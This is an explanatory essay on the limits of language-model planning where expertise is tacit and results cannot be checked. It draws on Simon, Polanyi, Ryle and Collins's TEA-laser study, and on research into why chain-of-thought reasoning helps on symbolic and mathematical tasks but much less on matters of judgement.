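# Limits of language-model planning where expertise is tacit and no procedure can be checked

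## What are a checkable workflow and tacit knowledge?

A checkable workflow is a known sequence of steps whose correctness someone can test along the way, or at least at the end. For example, a child can learn long division from a page of instructions and check the answer by multiplying. Tacit knowledge is what a skilled person knows how to do but has not put into words, or cannot. A doctor uses it to recognise a disease at a glance, and a physicist uses it to spot a hopeless experiment before running it. Language models reason and plan best on work that has explicit steps and some way to tell whether they came out right, but much expert work, including research, is not like that.

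A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by generating a continuation piece by piece. A chain of thought is the text of any intermediate steps the model writes out before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to produce long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps towards a goal. Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller tasks, solving those separately and combining the results. For example, an agent might survey a field by finding the papers, summarising each one and merging the summaries.

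### Three questions about a task

Three questions about a task can have different answers: whether anyone knows a procedure for it, whether someone can check each step, and whether someone can check the result. They look like a single question in school exercises because the answer to all three is usually yes. Checking a result can also be much quicker than finding it, as with a hard sudoku that may take an hour to solve and a minute to check.

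A task is checkable (many researchers write "verifiable") to the extent that someone can judge its result quickly, cheaply and reliably. A checker is anything that can distinguish right output from wrong, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a measurement or a human judge. Software tests run in seconds and cost almost nothing, but they miss faults that nobody thought to test for. A large clinical trial deserves far more trust, but takes years. Preparation can make checking easier, as the AI researcher Jason Wei illustrates in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* with the task of naming a Dutch footballer. A list of famous ones makes an answer easier to check, though some work often remains. Wei also holds that the more checkable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

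| Task | Does anyone know a procedure? | Can someone check each step? | Can someone check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | Yes | Yes, digit by digit | Yes, in seconds, by multiplying back |
| Finding a formal proof | Only rules for legal steps, no practical recipe for finding the right ones | Yes, by program | Yes, by program, almost beyond doubt |
| Getting a delicate laboratory technique to work | In part; written instructions omit things that matter | Often not, since nobody is sure which steps matter | Usually, if people agree on what success looks like |
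| Choosing a research problem | No, only rules of thumb | Hardly | After years, and then ambiguously |
| Judging a philosophical argument | In part: lay out the premises and test whether the conclusion follows | The logic, yes; the premises, often not | No test that all sides accept |

A formal proof is written in a language so strict that a computer can check every line. Nobody can tell a mathematician how to find such a proof, but the computer will reject any wrong line, so the searcher can make many bad guesses without accepting a false proof. Choosing a research problem has no comparable check. A project may fail because of a poor question, poor execution or bad luck, and nobody sees how the rejected projects would have gone.

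### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Herbert Simon (1973), an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave an early list of six characteristics that make a problem fit for a machine. He called a problem well structured to the extent that it has them and ill structured if it falls short. First, there must be a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must also be able to represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might reach or consider in between; every move from one state to another; and anything it may learn about the problem on the way. If the task involves acting on the world, the representation must match the laws of nature with complete accuracy. All of this must take only a practical amount of computation and search.

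On Simon's account, nearly every problem falls short of these conditions, including the standard examples. Finding proofs in formal logic meets the first condition because a proof checker exists. But people often find a proof by going outside the system, for instance by drawing an analogy with another theorem, and the knowledge they then use does not fit a space defined in advance. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it in practice, so a program maximises an approximate score and discovers from the opponent's reply how good the approximation was. Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game.

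Designing a house is much further from a checkable workflow. An architect who doesn't use a standard plan begins with no definite criterion for a good design and no fixed list of materials or forms. Architects can predict the finished building only roughly from models and drawings. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, for example, and no one foresaw that New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

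Simon did not conclude from this that machines cannot solve ill-structured problems. He thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague and shifted with the power of the solver. In his view, well-structured problems rarely occur in the world, and people create them by formalising ill-structured ones. Critics replied that the real thinking must then happen during the formalising, before the machine starts. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell answered that, if this were so, a person who faced a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, which is plainly false. Simon still granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems.

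Simon's examples have held up well. The chess programs of 1973 played modestly and today's beat every human player, even though a whole game counts as ill structured. AI has also had great success in mathematics, which Georgescu and Narayanamurti's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* attributes partly to how thoroughly mathematicians formalise and document their work. Both fields, however, have an excellent way to check results, by seeing who wins the game or whether the proof is valid.

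Policy has nothing of the kind. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) described a class of problems they called "wicked". They argued that nobody can give a definitive description of a policy problem, and that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. A faster machine helps a chess player who lacks the computing power to find the best move, but it is hard to see how one would supply the shared standard that citizens lack when they disagree about what is fair.

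### Polanyi and Ryle on knowing how

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." The standard example is a cyclist, who knows how to stay upright and so must in some sense know how to coordinate the muscular acts involved, but may have no idea what those acts are, or an entirely wrong idea.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A person knows a thing focally by attending to it, and subsidiarily by relying on it while attending to something else. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on the muscles. A person cannot be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke, and someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times, listening to its sound, soon loses its meaning. Motion studies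 can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and Polanyi thought them useful for training, but a learner who has practised these fragments must still discover the knack of combining them.

Recognition works in the same way. People can pick out a familiar face at once but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi included medical diagnosis and the classification of insects as examples. Specialists need years of practice to classify insects because textbooks list the signs of a species without conveying its look.

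In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) attacked the doctrine that acting intelligently means first considering true propositions about how to act and then following them. His main objection is that this leads to a regress. A person can consider propositions cleverly or stupidly, so if every clever act needed an earlier clever act of considering, no clever act could begin.

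Ryle imagined a strong chess player telling a weak one every rule and maxim the strong player can think of. The weak player can recite them all on demand but still plays badly, because it takes skill to see which maxim fits the position and how to apply it. Ryle borrowed a second case from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further premise, that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still does not see it. No number of extra premises will help, because the pupil lacks the ability to draw an inference.

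Ryle and Polanyi see different obstacles to writing expertise down. In Polanyi's example, a cyclist cannot give the instructions for riding. Ryle allowed that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but a reader may know the whole statement and be no better at the task.

### Collins and the TEA laser

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for this sort of knowledge in physics laboratories. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a carbon dioxide laser that ran at ordinary air pressure, at which an electrical discharge normally collapses into an arc. The device was small, its parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in days. In the summer of 1971, for *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), he located seven British laboratories that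 had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later visited five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or loans of staff, and their informant had to be someone who had made the laser work. Two respondents had tried and failed to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built one.

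Some of this was secrecy. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling the truth and nothing but the truth, "but not the whole truth". Secrecy cannot explain everything, though. The people at one source laboratory did not know which parts of their own advice mattered. They freely gave out the equations for the shape of their electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and a recipient found the electrodes impossible to make. Yet another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both worked perfectly.

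In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described the fault that kept many copies of the laser from working. Builders working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire from it to the top electrode too long, so the wire's inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high for the laser to fire. Builders who had visited a working laser had seen the capacitor raised on a metal frame, close to the electrode, and they built the same frame.

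Collins warned in the original paper that the case was probably unusually favourable to the thesis, since the field was new and its skills showed up in visible objects. Tim Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, raises a different doubt. Scientists at first copied the short wire without knowing that its length mattered. Thornton allows that this might count as tacit in some sense, but does not see how it counts as knowledge, since no one seems to have known about the wire. The doubt has some practical importance, because an interviewer can draw out what an expert has never bothered to say, but no interview would have revealed that the wire's length mattered.

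Collins later sorted tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of writing it down. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Trade secrets belong here, and so does the capacitor's position, once somebody has noticed it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do and its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
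- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. The rules of a language are an example, and so is knowing how to ride that bicycle through traffic.

Collins ranks relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge as weak, medium and strong in their resistance to being made explicit. Polanyi gave a formula even for a cyclist's balance, which is somatic: to correct a lean of angle α at speed v, steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by this formula, but a robot with quick enough reactions might. Collective knowledge is harder to put into a formula. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) contrast a salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which has to change with the company or people will take it for a joke or an insult. Collective knowledge is also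 the most disputed kind. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Stephen Turner objects that Collins turns a claim about what understanding logically requires into a factual claim about groups, and that a social account of how individuals interpret one another would explain as much.

### Tacit and uncheckable are different properties

People can sometimes judge whether an expert did something well even when the expert can't explain how they did it. Balancing on a bicycle is a highly tacit skill, but any bystander can see whether the rider has fallen off. Polanyi's own account relies on this kind of judgment, because it holds that performers know they got the muscular acts right from the success of the whole performance.

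It was also easy to tell when a TEA laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins had planned to compare the laser builders with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves in the early 1970s, but he realised that the comparison failed because no one could say which of the gravitational-wave detectors worked. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had reported a detection and others disputed it, so the physicists did not agree on whether a good detector should register anything at all. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, calls this the experimenters' regress: one needs the correct result to know whether the experiment was done properly, but needs a properly done experiment to know the correct result. Both groups depended on craft that they could not fully write down, but only the laser builders could see at once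 that they had failed, and try again.

The sapphire measurements in that paper fall between the two. A team in Moscow had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals ring for a very long time when struck, with a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Laboratories elsewhere could not get past about 50 million. Physicists in Glasgow finally exceeded 100 million in June 1999, after exchanging visits with the Russians and picking up habits such as greasing the suspension thread by running it behind an ear. Nearly every mistake drains energy from the crystal and lowers the reading, and very few raise it, so a high reading was good evidence of skill, while a low one was weak evidence either way. Before they had a high reading of their own, the Glasgow physicists relied on their judgment of the Russian team. They saw no high reading during a few days in Moscow in the summer of 1998,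 but they came away convinced that the Russian results were right because the Russians took care over their experiments and seemed trustworthy.

Ryle's argument against the intellectualists, by contrast, sets out its steps in plain English over sixteen printed pages and requires no apparatus, yet philosophers still disagree about whom it refutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* contests an interpretation framed in terms that Bengson and Moffett used in 2012, about 67 years after Ryle read the paper aloud. Judging arguments no doubt takes tacit skill too, as Carroll's pupil shows. But writing out more of the argument does not settle a dispute of this sort, whereas more detailed written instructions would have saved the laser builders months.

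Tacit skills and contested results call for different remedies. A learner can pick up a tacit skill without good instructions by trying, failing and adjusting, as long as the results are easy to judge. When the results are contested, nobody can show that they are right, even if the steps are explicit and anyone can follow them.

Choosing what to work on in science relies on tacit knowledge and has no checkable workflow. Researchers use the term "research taste" for skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and reading their results before the outcome is known. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987) lists formulating significant problems as a separate task from finding laws in data or testing theories. The economist W. Brian Arthur, whom Georgescu and Narayanamurti quote, counts knowing "what to ignore" as part of the "deep craft" of a field. Collins once sent a small group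 of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they all declined to pursue it. Their reasons included an unfamiliar journal, an unknown author and something about the style. Collins and Thorne trace these reasons largely to tacit knowledge built up in conversation among specialists, which they argue language models cannot currently reach. The physicists were very probably right, but when researchers ignore a paper, they don't run the experiments that would show if they were wrong to ignore it.

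## Why does reasoning step by step help when the steps are explicit?

Researchers had language models write out their working before the name "chain of thought" existed. According to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey of the early work, Nye and colleagues used intermediate computations, which they called scratchpads, mainly on problems about computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then got the same behaviour from a prompt alone. They put eight worked examples before the question, and PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that even without examples, adding "Let's think step by step" before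 the answer produced large gains in arithmetic and logic.

These prompts are now mostly obsolete because reasoning models write long chains of reasoning without being asked. The papers left open why the steps help. Later work offers four compatible explanations that make different assumptions about the task.

### More computation in sequence

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that read text as tokens (words or parts of words). To produce each token, a transformer passes the text once through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one before. It does a vast amount of computation in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another's results. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so a written step lets it start a new round of computation from the result of the last one. *Chain of Thought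 Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that the network's depth caps the number of serial computations when there are no written steps, and that writing T steps raises the number to T.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) counted the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, in a single pass through Google's Gemma 3 models. The chain was at most 4,490 operations long for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The true depth may be lower, since a shorter chain may produce the same output.

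Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve as the input length n grows, depending on how many steps it may write:

- With no steps, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. This almost certainly excludes tracking the state of a simple machine through a long series of inputs, or deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.
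- With a number of steps proportional to log n, it gains little or nothing. For the standard form of attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that such a model stays within TC⁰.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can track any machine that has a fixed number of states.
- With a number of steps polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

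In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and produces one written step for each step of the machine. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the network rescales its internal values. The claim that steps add power also depends on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe.

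Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, obtained a similar result for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. If one of the same conjectures holds, a transformer of fixed depth can answer either task directly at every length only if its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. Yet a transformer with five layers and a fixed size can write out the whole derivation for an arithmetic expression, reducing one operation at a time. Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on such tasks. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models that wrote out the steps learned complete solutions and could often handle longer problems than those in their training.

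These theorems show that some setting of a transformer's weights can carry out the steps, but not that training will find it. Feng and colleagues' models needed enough worked demonstrations to learn from. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas everyday questions are short. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that a related theorem guarantees failure only for prompts longer than about 10^(10^34) tokens. Kurtulush nevertheless found the expected pattern in three open models with up to 32 billion parameters. As questions needed more sequential operations, accuracy fell without written steps and stayed roughly level with them.

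The extra tokens may also help regardless of what they contain. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition maths problems immediately, with or without a meaningless count ("1 2 3 …") before the answer. The count raised accuracy from 45% to 51%. Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it cannot carry an intermediate result back to the model's first layer, because its content is the same whatever the model has computed.

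### Joining facts that rarely appear together

Steps may also help because related facts are often scattered across the training text. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) give the example of the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name their capitals, and its pages on cities describe their climates, but a page on a country seldom describes the climate of its capital. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then use the connection between Paris and its climate, which appears many times in the training text.

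A model that has rarely seen A and C together will estimate P(C|A) badly. If A gives information about C only through some B, the model can instead sum P(C|B) × P(B|A) over the possible values of B, and it may have learned both of those probabilities well. Prystawski and colleagues proved that this method is less biased than direct estimation for a simple chain of variables in which the learner only ever sees neighbours together. When their idealised learner directly estimates one variable from another that it has never seen alongside it, it gives every possible value the same probability. Going through the intermediate variables gives a weighted average of the true probability and this uniform one, which is always closer to the truth. For example, if the true probability is 0.9 and the uniform probability is 0.5, an average with 80% of the weight on the true probability is 0.82.

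They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds, each with 100 linked yes-or-no variables. Each training example showed only a small neighbourhood of variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. On those pairs, models that generated intermediate variables gave more accurate probabilities than models that answered directly. Models that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as models given an ideal set, but irrelevant variables did not help. Generating intermediate variables also gave no substantial benefit when each training example showed nearly all the variables.

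The most informative control kept small neighbourhoods but drew them from a different network, so variables that appeared together had little influence on one another. The models then learned few connections that were useful to chain together, and relied instead on how common each outcome was overall. Prystawski and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning has no reliable steps to use without accurate estimates of the individual links.

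*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar benefit in arithmetic. A model that has seen only single-digit products, multiplications by ten, and additions can still find 7 × 26 by computing 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The steps break a question unlike anything in training into familiar ones.

Full-sized language models also depend on writing out intermediate steps, though less than they used to. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could combine two of them when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they didn't write it out, they did no better than chance. Facts from the original training text are easier to combine. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT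 reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of three-step questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

Newer models can therefore answer without writing out some of the steps. They still need to have learned the fact behind each step, since Greenblatt built the questions from facts that language models already know.

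### Splitting one large choice into several small ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a question as a choice among N possible answers and ask how the error grows with N. They start with any trained classifier that chooses among m answers:

1. The classifier has learned from D examples, with D/m examples for each answer. The inputs vary in d independent ways, and d is called their intrinsic dimension.
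2. On its training examples the classifier gives the right answer a probability close to 1. The probability may drop between such an example and a new input. If K is the fastest rate at which the probability can change, the error is at most K times the distance to the nearest example with the same answer.
3. D/m examples spread through a region of d dimensions lie roughly (D/m)^(−1/d) apart, which equals m^(1/d) × D^(−1/d). With more possible answers, each has fewer examples, and the distance grows.
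4. The regions that belong to different answers share one space, so the smallest gap between them shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/d). The probability of an answer must fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 across that gap, so K must grow at least as fast as m^(1/d). Nadgir and colleagues assume that it grows no faster.
5. Multiplying K by the distance gives an error bound of c × m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d), where c is a constant.

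A model that answers directly makes one choice among all N possibilities, so the bound on its chance of error grows as N^(2/d). A model that writes steps chooses among m₁ options, then among m₂, and so on. If each path leads to a different answer, the numbers of options multiply to N. The chance of an error somewhere on the path is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so the bound grows as m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + …. The factor c × D^(−1/d) is the same in both cases because the same network, trained on the same examples, makes all the choices. Writing steps therefore lowers the bound whenever the sum is smaller than N^(2/d).

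If d = 4, each term is a square root. Choosing directly among 10,000 possible answers gives √10,000 = 100, while four steps of ten options each give 4 × √10, or about 12.6. These are relative sizes of the bound, not probabilities.

| Steps used to choose among 10,000 answers | Options per step | Relative error bound (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 8 | about 3.2 | 14.2 |

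With only four possible answers, choosing directly is better than choosing in steps. The direct choice gives √4 = 2, while two binary steps give √2 + √2, or about 2.8. The second step adds another chance of error, and making each choice smaller does too little to offset it.

For a given N, the sum is smallest when every step has the same number of options, m, which Nadgir and colleagues call the degree. Splitting the 10,000 answers into 1,000 options and then ten gives about 34.8, compared with 20 for two steps of a hundred. With equal steps, the number of steps is ln N / ln m, and the sum is (ln N / ln m) × m^(2/d). Setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives ln m = d/2, so the optimal degree is e^(d/2) and the optimal number of steps is (2/d) × ln N. In the example, this gives about 7.4 options per step and 4.6 steps, for a bound of about 12.5. More steps make the bound worse,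 as the last row of the table shows.

All of these figures are upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound does not prove that the error itself is smaller. Nadgir and colleagues treat the direct bound as the actual error, and they have some evidence for its shape. When an image classifier sorted photographs into meaningful groups, its error grew roughly as the number of groups to the power 0.31. Small transformers trained on artificial logic puzzles made the fewest errors when each step offered the same number of options. On maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 did best with chains of intermediate length, though Nadgir and colleagues do not regard this as proof that real models have an optimal length.

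Whether writing steps appears to help also depends heavily on d. If d were 20 in the example, the direct bound would be about 2.5 and the bound for four steps about 5.0, so writing steps would look harmful even with 10,000 possible answers. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that d may be hard to measure for a specific real task.

### Checking and going back

A mistake in an early step can spoil the rest of the chain. If a model computing 7 × 26 writes that 7 × 2 = 15, it may then add 150 and 42 and answer 192. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the error made in the final step from the error caused by reaching the wrong final question. They prove that if small differences can grow along the way, the second kind of error can be arbitrarily large even when the model is nearly right on every individual question.

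Reasoning models can limit the damage from mistakes by checking their work and backtracking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero to write its reasoning before its answer. During training, the model increasingly reflected on its work and explored alternative solutions, and at one point its use of the word "wait" in these reflections rose suddenly. It also improved greatly on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and coding.

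Some of this behaviour was present before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model DeepSeek started from already wrote "wait" and "verify the problem" in some answers. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) gives evidence that such habits matter for later learning. Its experiments used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Models that lacked four habits (checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal) improved much more under reinforcement learning if they were first given these habits through a little fine-tuning. Checking and backtracking mattered most, and both suit Countdown because a player can calculate the result and see whether it matches the target. The paper leaves open which habits would help in the same way with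 creative writing.

Much of what looks like checking has little effect on the answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined three open reasoning models on five benchmarks. In 84–89% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average before stopping. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity in the direction associated with confidence, it repeated itself about four times fewer and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. How long a model keeps checking therefore depends partly on an internal signal of confidence, which may not track whether the answer is right. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found that reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

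In the models that *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested, backtracking, or revisiting earlier steps, improved answers in arithmetic with altered rules but made them worse on factual questions. This is probably because a model can redo a calculation but has nothing new to check a misremembered date against. Training can improve a model's ability to check its work, at least where right answers are available. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to judge their own solutions became much better at detecting errors and needed far fewer tokens to solve a problem.

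### When the model cannot tell which steps are plausible

Nadgir and colleagues note that their derivation assumes the model can already identify the plausible next steps. They calculate only the error of choosing among those steps, not "the error of learning the tree itself". They expect this assumption to hold in mathematics, logical deduction and programming, but say that in creative writing the tree of possible steps is often ambiguous, if it exists at all.

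The builders of the TEA laser might have tried every shape of electrode without success, because the fault lay in the length of a wire that nobody had thought to vary. In the derivation, a step with few options has a low error bound. But if the right option is missing from the list, the chance of error at that step is 100%, however short the list is. The formula would therefore give the builders' problem a low error bound because they were considering few options, even though the omission of wire length made the problem hard to solve.

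When expertise is tacit, written steps still give a model extra computation, but the model has no procedure to follow. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, each written step carries out an instruction of a machine that already solves the problem, and Feng and colleagues' transformers learned from worked derivations. Nobody could have written such a derivation for building a working TEA laser in 1971. Even a partial procedure may be hard to learn if each stage calls for a different kind of move. Wang, Dong and Lei (*When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, 2026) found that steps reduce the number of examples a model needs when the same rule leads from each step to the next, and that this gain can vanish when the rule changes. Long division repeats a few moves, but framing a research question has little in common with interpreting an odd measurement.

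When the steps join facts, the weak point is the individual link. No text connected the length of the wire to the failure of the laser until somebody had noticed the connection. Before then, a model would have had no good estimate to chain, and Prystawski and colleagues' experiments suggest that it would have fallen back on whatever faults are most common in general. Zhang and colleagues' theory explicitly makes a related assumption, that correct answers to all the intermediate questions must lead to the correct final answer. If they do not, the error can be arbitrarily large.

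When a result can be tested, checking it can partly make up for not knowing the steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by trial and error, much as the laser builders could, because its reward depended on the final answer and nobody had to write out the reasoning first. Without such a test, a model choosing a research problem can reconsider its choice repeatedly, but it will use the same judgement each time.

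## How much does step-by-step reasoning help on matters of judgement?

If written steps help because they let a model carry out a known procedure, they should help most in tasks that have one, and the evidence from 2024 closely fitted this. In *To CoT or Not to CoT*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, in 1,218 experiments. Writing steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks (those a program could solve, such as sorting words), 12.3 in maths and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories combined, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

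Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same divide. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of maths problems, but made little or no difference on common sense, language understanding or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. On questions without one, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones.

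To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. The model first wrote a plan, as a Python program for maths or a set of formulas for logic. It then answered directly from the plan, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to a program that could execute it exactly. On many datasets, having a plan did not account for most of the gain. The model did much better when it worked through the plan than when it answered directly, and the external program usually did better still. They conclude that a chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out symbolic operations and keep track of the results. One commonsense question was where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day. Answering it takes some imagination but almost no symbolic operations.

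Such questions have answer keys, so the small gain cannot be due to results that are hard to check. They lack an agreed procedure, which may explain it. The exceptions fit this explanation too. Step-by-step reasoning significantly improved the scores of 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, whose designers built its questions to need several steps. Sprague and colleagues included only one test of long free-form answers, in which models planned a response before writing it and another model graded the result. Planning first improved the scores only slightly.

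Part of any measured gain from step-by-step reasoning may come from poor wording of the direct-answer prompt it is compared with. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to answer first and then justify the answer. The justification came too late to affect the answer, yet accuracy rose in 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The rise was usually no more than a few points, far too little to explain the gains from written steps in maths. Outside maths, however, the difference between reasoning and answering directly is often only about a point, which a change of wording can produce.

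### Tasks where putting thoughts into words does harm

People perform some tasks worse when they put their thinking into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted six such tasks from psychology and tested models on them with and without a chain of thought.

| Task | Why verbal thinking hurts people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar, given 15 examples | They absorb the pattern but cannot state it | Worse in most models; GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
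| Picking out a face from five that fit the same description | Words do not capture fine visual detail | Lower scores in all six models; GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learning the labels of ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | Explaining leads them to look for a simple rule | Slower in all three models; GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes instead of 2.9 |
| Noticing that two statements contradict each other | Explaining how both could be true hides the contradiction | Mixed; GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset |
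| Judging how much water a cup needs for it to reach the rim at a given tilt | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant difference |
| Choosing the best of four flats from a long list of facts | They cannot hold all the facts in memory | Mostly better; Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 50% to 62% on the closest choices |

The largest drop, 36.3 points, was on the grammar task. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, where guessing would give 50%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same 440 problems by answering directly. The researchers compared different models because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. GPT-4o's own results are better evidence, since its score fell 23.1 points when it reasoned step by step, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change.

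The face task is close to Polanyi's example of knowledge that people cannot put into words. All the faces in a set had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so any description in those terms fitted every candidate. The models could often pick the right face, but did so less often when they reasoned in words first.

In the vehicle task, one feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it had all ten labels right by the second or third pass. With a chain of thought, it still got only about eight right after 15 passes, the same number it would get by relying on the 80% feature. Strong instructions to match the licence plates removed this disadvantage. The model could therefore reason its way to the right labels, but without those instructions it wrote out a worse method than the one it used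 when answering directly.

The improvement on the flats is limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps with judgement, because the task had a procedure. Liu, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each fact about a flat and defined the best flat as the one with the highest average rating. The models' written reasoning amounted to adding up the importance of the features, whereas a person choosing a home rarely has a list of weights to add.

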